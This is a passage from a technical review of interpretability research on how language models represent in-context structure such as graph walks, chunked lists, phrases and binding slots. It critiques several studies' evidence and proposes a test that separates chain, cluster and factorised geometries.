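Words 3 and 4 are further apart than words 1 and 4, so the two-pair test would identify a factorised code, even though the averaging rule doesn't refer to rows or columns. The whole matrix is more informative, because under averaging the distance between opposite corners is barely different from the distance between words 3 and 4, whereas in a true grid it is much larger.

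The first two principal components of the new vectors account for 60% of the variation, up from 25%, and arrange the words in a grid. The middle row is about a quarter wider than the top row. Park and colleagues saw a similar bulge in Llama's map and attributed it to the walk visiting central words more often, but averaging produces a bulge even if every word counts equally. Averaging also lowers the energy. The linked pairs' share of the squared distance summed over all pairs falls from 33% to 20%. Therefore, neither a grid in a plot nor a falling energy shows that a model has inferred a map.

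### What copying leaves unexplained

Previous-token heads work from the start of a prompt, but the grid appears late, as Arditi acknowledges. More averaging can't fully explain the delay, because Park and colleagues always averaged over the latest 50 tokens, so the number of tokens stopped growing once the prompt reached that length. The hidden states themselves must change as the prompt grows.

*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a possible explanation. In its mathematical model, hidden states converge towards the graph's structure both as the prompt lengthens and from layer to layer, because the model is biased towards patterns that vary smoothly over the graph. This resembles repeated averaging, with each layer averaging the output of the one before. The theory appeared before Arditi's article, and Park and colleagues do not seem to have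 published a reply to it.

Their original paper does contain evidence that the map affects predictions. They changed the first two principal components of the current word's hidden state to match those of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Matching three components raised the figure to 68%. They describe the causal link as strong but incomplete.

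An informal replication by jackransome, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, supports the same conclusion. Removing a three-dimensional subspace that contained the map lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. Removing 32 "copy heads" lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20%, close to chance (18.8%). The post wrongly reports that Arditi destroyed the geometry by removing induction heads, but this error doesn't affect its own measurements.

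These interventions show that the map's directions matter, but not that the model uses them to determine a location. In the averaging example, each principal component is a combination of the words' vectors. Moving "apple" to the position of "sand" therefore makes its hidden state more like that of "sand", which could lead an induction head to copy the words that followed "sand". The replication also found that rearranging the same words produced a map in an almost unrelated subspace. This fits a map built from the vectors of each word's neighbours better than a general-purpose map with fixed axes.

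Copying word pairs is also only the simplest form of induction. When a word has been followed by several different words earlier in the prompt, some attention heads use the wider context to choose among them, according to *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025).

### Communities become clusters

Averaging neighbours produces clusters instead of a grid if the graph contains dense communities. For example, a graph might have three groups of five words, with every pair of words in a group linked and only a few links between groups. For a word with no outside links, averaging adds a quarter of each of the other four vectors in its group. The squared distance between two such words is then 1.125 if they share a group and 2.5 if they don't. If we ignore the links between groups, a second round of averaging changes these squared distances to 0.63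 and 6.9. The result is close to a pure cluster geometry, although the calculation doesn't explicitly represent groups.

Neuroscientists have used such graphs to study how people divide experience into events. *Facilitating open-science with realistic fMRI simulation* describes an experiment in which people watched 15 abstract images in an order set by a random walk. The walk tended to stay in one community for a long time before moving to another, and people came to treat these moves as boundaries between events. If every image has the same number of links, the next image is equally hard to predict at every step, so surprise alone can't explain the boundaries. This avoids the problem Peng and colleagues raised about chunked syllables.

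Recordings from single neurons suggest that people learn this kind of structure quickly. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* reports that neurons in and near the hippocampus gradually came to reflect the graph behind a sequence of images, although participants were not told to learn it. The neurons' activity also reflected which images were likely to come next, so it is again unclear whether they represent a map of the graph or predictions of the next image.

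Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3 70B on a graph with three communities of five nodes. The model read a walk of 401 observations, with new random node names in each of 20 repetitions. After about 100 steps, it predicted valid next nodes almost perfectly. A two-dimensional layout of its hidden states showed the graph's structure emerging across the layers, and from the middle layers onwards a linear probe could identify the nodes that connect communities.

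Demircan and colleagues compared the model's features with the successor representation, which describes each node by how often a walk from it will visit every other node, giving less weight to later visits. If P contains the probabilities of moving from one node to another and γ is the discount for each step, it equals

I + γP + γ²P² + …

They found strong correlations and interpreted them as evidence that the model learns by temporal difference learning, which corrects errors in predictions about future states. But Arditi's averaging rule is I + P, the first two terms of this series with γ = 1, and further rounds of averaging bring in the later powers of P. Copying would therefore also produce a match with the successor representation.

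The same effect could mislead a study of chunked lists. If a prompt repeats the list K T B, R M F, L D S many times and shuffles the letters within each chunk, the letter before K will be T or B two thirds of the time. Previous-token heads would then make the letters in each chunk cluster, even if the model kept no chunk index. Using new letters in every list and averaging by place instead of by letter prevents this.

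### Using the map for something else

A model that has inferred a map should be able to use it after the walk ends. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. Besides the energy, they measured the correlation, across all pairs of words and not just linked ones, between the distance between two words' hidden states and the number of steps between the words on the graph. Both measures generally improved with longer prompts, as in the original study.

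The models reliably predicted a valid next word when they could continue the walk directly. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, after several formatting tokens. The map was equally clear in both cases, so a poor map does not explain the failure. A plausible explanation is that the models were copying. An induction circuit copies what followed the current token earlier in the text, but at the start of a reply the current token is a formatting token, which has no neighbours on the graph.

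In a second task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down", and asked the model to apply the rule to a new word. The models reached about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid. For a one-step rule, this is not far above the roughly 30% expected from guessing randomly among observed neighbours. The two-step result is more interesting because the model can't get the answer by copying a pair of adjacent words from the walk. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so those models could often work out the rule.

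The words' representations also matched the graph less closely in the examples than in the walk. Neighbour averaging predicts this, because the token before a word in an example is usually not its neighbour on the graph. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert", meaning a researcher can detect them but the model makes little use of them in a new task.

### Straighter paths through the layers

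The studies described so far average each word's representations over many appearances. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead follows the path of hidden states in Gemma-2-27B from one token to the next and measures the angle between successive steps. The angle is 0 degrees on a straight line and 120 degrees if the points are unrelated and equally far apart. Straightening is how much the average angle falls from the first layer to a later one.

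In natural text, the path straightened most in layers 15 to 25, and much less when the words were in random order. On a six-by-six grid of words, short test walks had straighter paths after a long prompt than after a short one. Across five prompt lengths, straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid neighbours. But two quantities that both rise with prompt length will usually correlate strongly across five points, and Hosseini and colleagues did not intervene on the paths to test whether they affect predictions.

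To check for copying, they included the whole test walk earlier in some prompts. This made almost no difference, which they take as a sign that the model does more than copy. But an induction circuit can work with pairs of words. The grid has 120 possible moves, so a walk of 1,024 words already contains each of them eight or nine times on average, and one more repetition should add little even if the model only copies.

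Hosseini and colleagues' hierarchical grid is a better test. Each of its 16 hidden nodes had four words with related meanings, and the prompt showed one of the four at random on each visit. They left some pairs of words from neighbouring nodes out of the prompt, then used those pairs in the test walks. The model still predicted the second word of these pairs more strongly than words from unconnected nodes, though less strongly than words it had seen in transitions between the same nodes. Exact copying of pairs can't explain this, but a looser form of copying could. If one animal often precedes one kind of food, a model may predict that food after another animal too. Using unrelated words at each node would distinguish this possibility from a learned hidden graph.

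Copying can also produce straightening. If each hidden state is the current word's vector plus the previous word's, and no word recurs within a few steps, the angle between successive steps falls from 120 to 90 degrees. A straighter path also doesn't mean that the words form a chain. A walk from "apple" to "bird" and back reverses direction on a map of the words, regardless of the path the individual hidden states take.

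The pattern did not hold for all kinds of prompt. In tasks with several example questions and answers, such as countries and their capitals, the path straightened over the repeated formatting between question and answer, but not consistently over the answers themselves. In a riddle task, the answers' paths became less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different tasks, so a geometry found in random walks may not appear when a model has to recall a list.

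### Separating the past from the present

If a word's place on the map comes from earlier tokens, it should be in the part of the hidden state that those tokens can predict. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that estimates this part using attention over earlier hidden states and treats the perpendicular remainder as new information.

They developed it as an alternative to standard sparse autoencoders, which describe each hidden state as a combination of a few learned directions. These autoencoders treat successive tokens as independent, but in two pretrained models, up to 80% of the variation in a hidden state lay in the space spanned by the previous 500 hidden states. The number of dimensions needed to describe the hidden states also grew as the text went on. An autoencoder that allows too few active directions can break a continuous shape into separate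 patches, which could make a chain or a grid look like clusters.

Lubana and colleagues report that the predictable part captures the structure of representations learned in a prompt. This supports the idea that the map comes from context, but it doesn't establish whether the model infers a graph or copies neighbours, since both require using earlier tokens.

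## Nested chunks and phrases

In a random walk, the groups exist only in the graph that generates the text. Other experiments build the groups into the text itself, so a model can predict the next token only by tracking the current group.

### Chunks made of chunks

In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues made sequences of this kind from a few tokens drawn at random from a model's vocabulary. A second-order chunk is one ordering of all the tokens, such as abc, bca or cba for three tokens a, b and c. A second-order prompt repeats each chunk many times, in shuffled order. A third-order chunk is a fixed sequence of second-order chunks, such as abc cba bca, and a third-order prompt shuffles repetitions of several of these. The main second-order prompts used four orderings of eight tokens, each appearing eight times,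 for a total of 256 tokens. The third-order prompts had 512 tokens.

A simple induction head fails on these prompts because a token has different successors in different chunks. For example, c is followed by a in bca but by b in cba. The head has to pick out the earlier occurrences that belong to the same type of chunk.

Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the sequences. In each model, some induction heads in the later layers learned over the course of the prompt to attend to the right successors, while those in earlier layers did not. Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the performance of the two smaller models to chance and severely impaired the largest, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This test removed both kinds of induction head, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the ones that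 adapt.

An adaptive head needs some signal of which chunk it is in. To find the source of this signal, Saanum and colleagues averaged each head's output over each chunk, then trained a linear probe to tell whether the chunk was of the same type as the one before it. For second-order chunks, the probe was more than 90% accurate on several heads' outputs. For third-order chunks, accuracy was lower but well above chance, and only heads in later layers gave this result.

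One of the best heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attends to the previous token, but copying that token's identity can't explain the head's score. Every chunk in a prompt contains the same tokens, so when a chunk repeats the one before it, the average of the copied tokens is always the same. When the type changes, the average shifts by the difference between the two chunks' last tokens, and it shifts the opposite way if the same two chunks come in reverse order. A linear probe can't detect both shifts without misclassifying the repeats, which limits its accuracy to 75% if repeats and changes count equally, as in the study. So the vectors that this head copies must already contain information from further back.

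An ablation supports this reading. Without that head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select successors from the right type of chunk. Stacked heads that each attend one token back can therefore relay context over longer distances. Removing every head with a probe accuracy above 85% sharply worsened the models' predictions and the accuracy of their induction heads. The results generally held in four more models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families.

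### From circuit to geometry

The study did not measure distances between hidden states, so the circuit provides little evidence about chain, cluster or factorised geometry. Its probes decoded a match between neighbouring chunks, not the chunk index or the within-chunk position. A chunk's type describes its contents, so bca is the same type whether it comes first or twentieth in the prompt. Because the chunks come in shuffled order, the chunk index does not help predict the next token, and a model does not need to keep it for this task.

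The result constrains the geometry in one way, because an adaptive head can choose between the two kinds of c only if their hidden states differ in directions that the head reads. Several arrangements would meet this condition. The states might form one cluster per chunk type or a grid with separate axes for token and type, or each combination of token and type might have its own unrelated direction.

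Good recall of a chunked list is poor evidence that a model has represented the chunks. For example, the nine letters in the list K T B, R M F, L D S are all different, so after one reading, a simple induction head could recite the list perfectly without any record of the chunks.

### Recurring patterns of activity

Other work looks for chunks in a network's activity instead of its input. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) defines a chunk as a pattern that recurs across some of a network's units, and proposes three ways to find such patterns.

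Discrete sequence chunking suits small networks. It sorts each unit's activity into a few levels, so that the state of the whole network at each moment becomes a short string of digits. It then merges strings that often follow one another into longer entries, much as text compression does. Population averaging suits large networks and needs labels. It averages the hidden states at every occurrence of a word and keeps the units whose activity stays close to that average. A new hidden state counts as an occurrence of the word if it falls within a set distance of the average in those units. Unsupervised chunk discovery works without labels by learning a dictionary of vectors such that each hidden state points in nearly the same direction as one of them.

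Wu and colleagues tried the first method on recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a single hidden state forward. A network with 12 units learned to predict sequences in which ABCD appeared among runs of E. A lookup table that mapped the network's digit strings to letters then identified the current letter perfectly on test data. When the vocabulary was CDAB, AB and ABCD, so that CD meant different things in different words, a trained network had more distinct states than an untrained one, which suggests it had learned to separate the two uses of CD.

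To vary the depth of the hierarchy, they started with four letters and repeatedly joined pairs of existing words into new ones. Networks trained on deeper vocabularies yielded more and longer patterns. However, each round of joining also adds words, so the extra patterns could reflect the larger vocabulary rather than the nesting. A comparison with a flat vocabulary that has the same number of words and the same word lengths would separate the two explanations. The method also merges whatever recurs, so if each letter had exactly one hidden state, it would find the same long patterns in the network as in the text.

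In Llama 3 8B, population averaging detected words such as "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" with few errors, and the method also worked in models with quite different architectures. Imposing the pattern for "cheese" on a hidden state steered the model's text towards cheese, and setting the relevant units to zero could make the model avoid the word. The method could also detect more abstract groupings. After training on 20 stories in which someone visits a food shop, buys something, eats it and reacts, it distinguished new stories that followed this sequence from stories that did not.

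The most relevant finding for sequences is that Wu and colleagues extracted distinct patterns for "cheese" as the current token, as a token one or two steps back, and as a token still to come. Predicting the word involved fewer units than representing it as the current token. The model's code for a word therefore varies with the word's position relative to the current token, whereas the chunk index counts from the start.

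These methods can't distinguish between the three shapes, because they describe every representation as a set of separate patterns. A ball around an average shows that a word's hidden states lie close together, but not how the balls for different words are arranged. The unsupervised dictionary could also make a smooth chain look like clusters, as sparse autoencoders can. The dictionary also fit Llama's hidden states only loosely. In layer 10, the typical cosine between a hidden state and its best match was about 0.5, an angle of about 60 degrees.

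### Trees that appear during training

A grammar has a deeper hierarchy than a list. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) trained a 17-million-parameter model on text from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Such a grammar is a set of rules that expand a symbol into smaller symbols with given probabilities. In theirs, a document expands into segments, segments into sentences, and sentences into subjects, verbs and objects. They also trained an identical model on text in which each token depended only on a fixed number of preceding tokens.

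To look for the tree in the model's activations, they used a structural probe. It learns a matrix B so that the squared distance between two words' hidden states, after multiplication by B, approximates the number of steps between the words in the parse tree:

|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ steps between words i and j

Linking the words that are closest under this measure produces a tree, which is scored by the share of the true tree's links it recovers. The model began to put its probability on grammatically valid next tokens early in training, by about 4,000 steps. The tree scores rose later, reaching about 0.9 in layers 5 to 10 of 16 but staying lower in the first and last layers.

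The late rise is good evidence that the model learned this geometry, since a property of the architecture would have been present from the start. The value of 0.9 is harder to interpret, because in a sentence with only a subject, a verb and an object, a rule that links each word to the next would probably recover many of the same links.

The tree also differs from all three candidate shapes. Suppose the nine-item list is a tree with one branch per chunk and one twig per letter. Two letters in the same chunk are two steps apart, up to the branch and down again, and two letters in different chunks are four steps apart. These distances are double those in the table of 1s and 2s that Pearson correlation does not distinguish from a pure cluster, so the tree is an equal mixture of the cluster and unstructured shapes. The tree has no order among the chunks and no positions shared across them, so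 a perfect fit to it would not support a chain or a grid.

Rohweder and colleagues connect the geometry to induction heads, which appeared in the grammar-trained model after about 6,000 steps but never appeared in the second model. They conclude that hierarchy is sufficient but not necessary for such mechanisms to emerge. The comparison may overstate the role of hierarchy. In the second model's training text, the probabilities of each next token were fixed for the whole corpus, so a model that memorised them could not improve its predictions by copying from earlier in a document. Flat text with repetition inside each document would be a better control.

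### Phrases as a rhythm

Work on sentences has borrowed a technique from neuroscience called frequency tagging. If people hear four words per second, with every two words forming a phrase and every four a sentence, brain activity that follows phrases should repeat twice per second (2 Hz) and activity that follows sentences once per second (1 Hz). In *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, An, Song and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to six language models. They joined four-word English sentences such as "fat rat sensed fear", or four-syllable Chinese ones, into a continuous text and recorded each neuron in the models' feed-forward blocks. They then calculated the frequency spectrum of each neuron's activity, treating the words as if they had arrived at 4 Hz.

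A neuron counted as a sentence or phrase neuron if the 1 or 2 Hz component of its activity fell outside the range found in 1,000 random shufflings of that activity, and also stood out against its response to sentences with their words in random order.

All six models contained both kinds of neuron. Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and GLM-4 had most of them in later layers, GPT-2 in middle layers, and Gemma in early layers. These neurons made up at most 11% of a layer in Llama 2 and 4.5% in its successor, Llama 3.1. The peak fell from 27% in Gemma to 22% in Gemma 2. An and colleagues suggest that the newer models may use neurons for more complex tasks instead, but did not test this.

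Since a model has no clock, the frequencies are only labels for periods. If we pretended that the words arrived at 8 Hz, the same neurons would peak at 2 and 4 Hz. What the method measures is how a neuron's activity depends on a word's place in the sentence. Let a₁ to a₄ be its average activity at the four places. Up to a common scale, the two peaks have the heights

sentence peak = √((a₁ − a₃)² + (a₂ − a₄)²)

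phrase peak = |a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄|

A neuron that responds only to the first word of each sentence has a₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, so both peaks have height 1, and it shows a phrase peak even though it doesn't track phrases. A neuron that responds to nouns would also show a phrase peak. "Fat rat sensed fear", like most of the English sentences, has nouns in second and fourth place, which gives a phrase peak of 2 and no sentence peak. An and colleagues included the random-order sentences because earlier research had shown that regularities in word type can produce such peaks. But shuffling the words destroys both the phrases and the regular placement of nouns, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. The word-pair experiment by Jin, Lu and Ding was better protected against this problem, because it compared streams in which the words were related in the same way but the pairs began at different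 points.

The results for more natural sentences have the same problem. With sentences of nine words or syllables, peaks appeared at about 0.44, 0.89, 1.33 and 1.78 Hz. An and colleagues link these to whole clauses, half-sentence breath groups, three-character phrases and a faster alternation, but the four frequencies are 4/9 Hz and two, three and four times that. Almost any activity that repeats every nine words will have components at these frequencies, whatever the phrases inside the sentence.

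A peak at the sentence rate, like the brain's response to word pairs, is evidence of a code for position within a chunk but not of a code for chunk index.

### The comparison with brain recordings

An and colleagues also recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 26 native Chinese speakers as they listened to similar sentences. Electrodes that followed phrases became rarer from the primary auditory cortex to the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in grammar, while those that followed sentences became more common. Across 12 regions, the shares of the two kinds of electrode correlated at −0.17 in the left hemisphere and −0.20 in the right. In the models, by contrast, the numbers of sentence and phrase neurons rose and fell together across layers, with correlations from 0.75 in GPT-2 to 0.99 in Gemma 2.

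They conclude that the brain separates phrases from sentences and that the models process them together. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it appears. With 12 regions, a correlation of −0.17 is compatible with true values from about −0.7 to 0.4. The models' high correlations could also arise partly because any neuron tied to one place in the sentence tends to contribute to both peaks.

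A second analysis used RSA to compare each layer with each electrode channel, based on distances between the spectra for six sets of sentences rather than between words. For each layer, An and colleagues averaged the correlations of the 100 best-matching channels. For the sentence materials, GPT-2 scored 0.65 in the left hemisphere and 0.44 in the right, and Llama 3.1 scored 0.51 and 0.41.

Six sets give only 15 pairwise distances, so two unrelated tables of distances will often correlate at 0.3 or more. If there were 2,000 channels and none were related to the model, the best 100 would still average about 0.55. A hemisphere with more electrodes would also score higher by chance. A second method, which predicted the brain responses from the models' activity, again gave higher scores in the left hemisphere, but it too averaged the best 100 channels. Like the first method, it scored Llama 3.1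 below Llama 2 for sentences (0.463 against 0.472), but it reversed their order for phrases (0.451 against 0.446). The ranking of models therefore seems too unstable to interpret.

### An early test of rival hypotheses

Lepori and McCoy had already used RSA in 2020 to compare hypotheses about sentence structure within one language model. Besides the verbs described earlier, they studied pronouns. In "the person believes that the politician loves himself", "himself" refers to the nearer noun, "politician". If "him" replaces "himself", the pronoun refers to the farther noun, "person". In both cases, BERT's vectors for the pronoun matched the noun it referred to better than the other noun, with scores of 0.717 against 0.696 for "himself" and 0.726 against 0.715 for "him". The differences are small, but neither a preference for the nearer noun nor one for the farther noun could explain both.

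They also found that the vector BERT uses to summarise a whole sentence reflected the main verb most, which is consistent with grammars that treat the verb as the head of the sentence. In simple sentences with an object, the verb scored 0.301, the object 0.185 and the subject 0.113. They could not explain why the object scored higher than the subject.

They tried to answer the first two questions with a linear classifier, giving it the vector for a verb or pronoun alongside a vector for another word, but it did no better than always choosing the most common answer. This is probably a limitation of the classifier more than of BERT, because a weighted sum of two vectors can't test whether they match.

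### A design for the three-way test

No published experiment seems to compare chain, cluster and factorised models on chunked lists in a pretrained language model. The closest studies, on nested text, track the contents of chunks, the presence of words, distances in a tree or position alone. A direct test could use the nine-item list and follow the pronoun experiment by changing the structure while keeping the order of the items fixed.

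The materials would be thousands of lists of nine random letters, each in two versions. The first version has equal chunks (K T B, R M F, L D S) and the second has unequal chunks (K T, B R M, F L D S). Every letter keeps its overall place t, but many change their chunk index c or their within-chunk position p. Averaging the hidden states by place within each version gives two sets of nine points per layer. The table shows how the predicted squared distances change from the first version to the second.

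| Pair of items | Chain | Cluster | Factorised | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 5 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 9 → 9 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Moving the boundaries does not change a chain. In a cluster geometry, it makes items 3 and 4 coincide. In a grid, it brings items 3 and 4 closer together and moves items 1 and 4 apart. It also breaks the rule t = 3c + p, so a regression no longer has to separate three variables when two of them determine the third. The separators between letters would have to be matched carefully, since an extra comma could itself push two items apart.

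The experiment also needs a task that depends on the chunks. Answering "Which letter is second in the second group?" requires both c and p, whereas answering "Which letter is fifth?" requires only t. The question has to come before the list, or it can't affect the letters' hidden states. Comparing the hidden states under the two questions would show whether the geometry depends on the task, as the work on dates suggests it might.

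The analysis would fit the whole distance matrix with separate terms for chunk identity, chunk order, position, and the product of chunk order and position, plus a constant for the unstructured part. The strictest test would fit the weights on lists with one set of chunk boundaries and use them to predict distances in lists with another. Fitting simulated data from each shape beforehand would show whether the analysis can distinguish the shapes.

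An intervention would then test whether the model uses the geometry. In the first version of the list, R is the first letter of the second group and M is the second. A researcher could measure the difference between first and second position in the other two groups, then use it to swap the position components of R and M. If the model relies on a position axis that all the groups share, it should now answer R when asked for the second letter. If the swap works only with a difference measured in the second group, each group has its own code for position, and the geometry is not a grid.

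## Separate subspaces for position, role and item

If each chunk has its own code for position, then position and chunk interact, so the step from first to second place differs between chunks. In a factorised code, that step is the same in every chunk and perpendicular to the step between chunks. A representation can meet one of these conditions but not the other, so each needs its own test.

Researchers have mostly run such tests on variables other than position, such as a word's grammatical class or the hidden rule of a game. One study of how models link names to attributes tested a variable similar to position in a sequence.

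### Main effects and an interaction

Let h(c,p) be the average hidden state for position p in chunk c. It splits into four parts:

h(c,p) = m + a(c) + b(p) + g(c,p)

Here m is the mean of all nine averages. The main effect of chunk, a(c), is the mean of the three averages in chunk c, minus m. The main effect of position, b(p), is the mean of the three averages at position p, minus m. The interaction, g(c,p), is whatever remains. If every combination counts equally, the squared lengths of the last three parts add up to the total variation around m, so each part has a share of it. For the nine-item list, the shares are:

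| Shape | Chunk | Position | Interaction | Angle between main effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0° |
| Cluster | 100% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Factorised | 50% | 50% | 0% | 90° |
| Unstructured | 25% | 25% | 50% | 90° |

Neither the chain nor the grid has an interaction, so only the angle between their main effects distinguishes them. The main effects are also perpendicular in the unstructured shape, so a right angle is evidence for a grid only if the interaction is small.

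An effect with three or more values can span a plane or a larger subspace. To compare two effects, researchers therefore often report an overlap, the fraction of one effect's squared length that lies inside the other's subspace. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the second contains the first. For two directions, it is the squared cosine of the angle between them.

The smallest example has two chunks of two items. Three numbers describe each hidden state below, and the two versions differ only in the last item.

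| Item | Without interaction | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1, first | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Chunk 1, second | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Chunk 2, first | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Chunk 2, second | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |

In the version without an interaction, the step from first to second item is (0, 2, 0) in both chunks. Chunk and position each account for half of the variation, and their effects are perpendicular.

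In the other version, the step is (0, 2, 0) in chunk 1 and (0, 0, 2) in chunk 2. The mean is (1, ½, ½), the chunk effects are ±(1, −½, ½), and the position effects are ±(0, ½, ½). Subtracting these leaves an interaction of ±(0, ½, −½). The shares are 60% for chunk, 20% for position and 20% for the interaction. The main effects are still perpendicular, because their dot product is −¼ + ¼ = 0. The interaction is perpendicular to the position effect but not to the chunk effect, and a third of its squared length lies along the chunk direction.

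A linear probe trained on all four items would not distinguish the two versions. In both, the second and third numbers add up to 0 for first items and 2 for second items, so the probe can decode position perfectly.

### Training in one chunk and testing in another

Cross-condition generalisation does detect the difference. A classifier trained to separate first from second items in chunk 1 learns to use the second number. It also classifies chunk 2 perfectly when there is no interaction, but with the interaction it labels both items in chunk 2 as first items, so its accuracy there is at chance (50%).

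A related measure, the parallelism score, is the average cosine between the steps in different conditions. It is 1 without the interaction and 0 with it.

Neither the parallelism score nor the transfer test measures whether chunk and position are at right angles. On a chain, every step points the same way, so the parallelism score is a perfect 1. Transfer accuracy can also be fairly high. Suppose a classifier learns to separate chunk 1 from chunk 2 using only their first items, which are at places 1 and 4 on the line. It puts the boundary at 2.5. When tested on the other items, at places 2, 3, 5 and 6, it gets only place 3 wrong, so its accuracy is 75% even though the representation has no separate code for chunks. A claim of factorised geometry therefore needs a measurement of the angle as well as the transfer test.

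### Words and their grammatical classes

The most thorough use of this decomposition on pretrained models concerns words. The word "walk" can be a noun or a verb, and a model might represent "walk" as a verb by adding a general verb component to a general component for "walk". *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' representations contain anything beyond the sum of two such components. The study used 78 words that occur as both nouns and verbs, and 49 nouns that occur as both subjects and objects. It covered six models from two families, Pythia and a version of OPT trained on child-level text, with hidden states of 768, 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions.

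A typical word occurred only 15 to 19 times in each class, so differences between those few sentences could look like an interaction. To reduce this risk, Houghton and colleagues estimated every component separately from each half of the sentences and measured its size by the dot product of the two estimates, because chance differences between the halves tend to cancel. They also rescaled each dimension by its standard deviation so that a few unusually large dimensions would not dominate.

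At the deepest layer, the word accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation among the noun and verb averages, the class for 5% to 10%, and the interaction for 10% to 25%. For subjects and objects, the interaction was smaller, at 5% to 9%. The interaction was almost absent at the embedding layer and grew with depth. We would expect this, because the two uses of a word start from the same token and only the text before it can make them differ.

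With two classes, the interaction for "walk" is half the difference between its noun-to-verb step and the average step, so we can estimate how parallel different words' steps are. In the largest Pythia model, the class effect had a share of 8.4% and the interaction 24.6%, which implies a typical cosine of about 0.25 between the steps of two different words. The words share a direction for the change from noun to verb, but most of each word's step is specific to that word.

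The main effects were nearly perpendicular to each other, while the interaction overlapped with both. The figures below are for nouns and verbs in the three Pythia models. Chance is the overlap with a randomly oriented subspace of the same size.

| Width | Word and class overlap | Multiple of chance | Interaction's overlap with both | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.0058 | 4.6 | 0.231 | 4.2 |
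| 1,024 | 0.0067 | 6.9 | 0.239 | 6.1 |
| 2,048 | 0.0055 | 11.3 | 0.209 | 9.7 |

An overlap of 0.0055 corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees, which is close enough to perpendicular that removing the class direction would leave more than 99% of the word effect in place. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions are closer still, typically within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle, so the overlap is 11 times what chance predicts. This small overlap matters for whether the model represents the two variables as entirely unrelated, but hardly at all for whether one code interferes with the other.

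Houghton and colleagues conclude that the components become less orthogonal as models get wider, but this is true only relative to chance. Chance overlap falls in inverse proportion to width, so a nearly constant raw overlap becomes a growing multiple of it. Between the narrowest and widest model in each family, the raw overlap fell in seven of the eight comparisons, which covered both kinds of grammatical class and both kinds of overlap. It would be better for a study of chunked lists to report both the raw overlap and its ratio to chance, and to base claims about the shape on the raw overlap.

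In a further test, Houghton and colleagues removed the word effect and the shared class direction, then trained a probe to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses. It was 94% accurate in the largest Pythia model and 90% in the largest model of the other family. This confirms that the interaction is consistent across sentences, but it reveals little about the interaction's content, although Houghton and colleagues take it as evidence that the interaction carries information about class. With two classes, the interaction for "walk" as a noun is exactly the opposite of the interaction for "walk" as a verb, so any sizeable interaction would let such a probe succeed.

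Some of the interaction may also come from the network rather than from language. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which combined word and class by addition. On these additive languages, networks with a nonlinear activation still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms. The interaction was tiny, with a median share of 0.6% at the greatest width. We should therefore not reject a grid for a chunked list just because the interaction differs from zero. A share near the unstructured shape's 50% would be a much better reason.

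This study measures grammatical role but not position. The two are separate variables, although subjects and objects tend to come at different places in an English sentence.

### Binding slots

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, used a task much closer to a chunked list. A prompt such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" gives two pairs and then repeats a name, and the model has to produce that name's attribute, "tall". Each pair is a chunk of two, so a name's binding slot, meaning the pair it belongs to, is a chunk index with two values. Li and Webb trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on this task, using arbitrary tokens instead of real words.

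To find the attention heads that handle the slot, they swapped activations between prompts that listed the same pairs in opposite orders. To find the heads that handle the attribute, they swapped activations between prompts that paired the names with different attributes. They then wrote 20 problems in both orders, always ending with the same name, and compared the heads' outputs at that name across the 40 prompts.

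For the heads that handle the slot, the similarity table had two blocks, because outputs were similar whenever the names belonged to the same slot, whatever the tokens. The table for the attribute heads had the same two blocks, plus a diagonal linking the two versions of each problem, which indicates a code for particular tokens. So the slot heads encode the slot, while the attribute heads encode both slot and token.

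An intervention gives stronger evidence that the slot code is general. Li and Webb took the hidden states at the final name and averaged them separately for names from the first pair and names from the second. When they subtracted one average and added the other, the model switched to the other pair's attribute every time, even for names not used to calculate the averages. This shows that the same slot difference works for different tokens. This kind of swap would test a chunked list.

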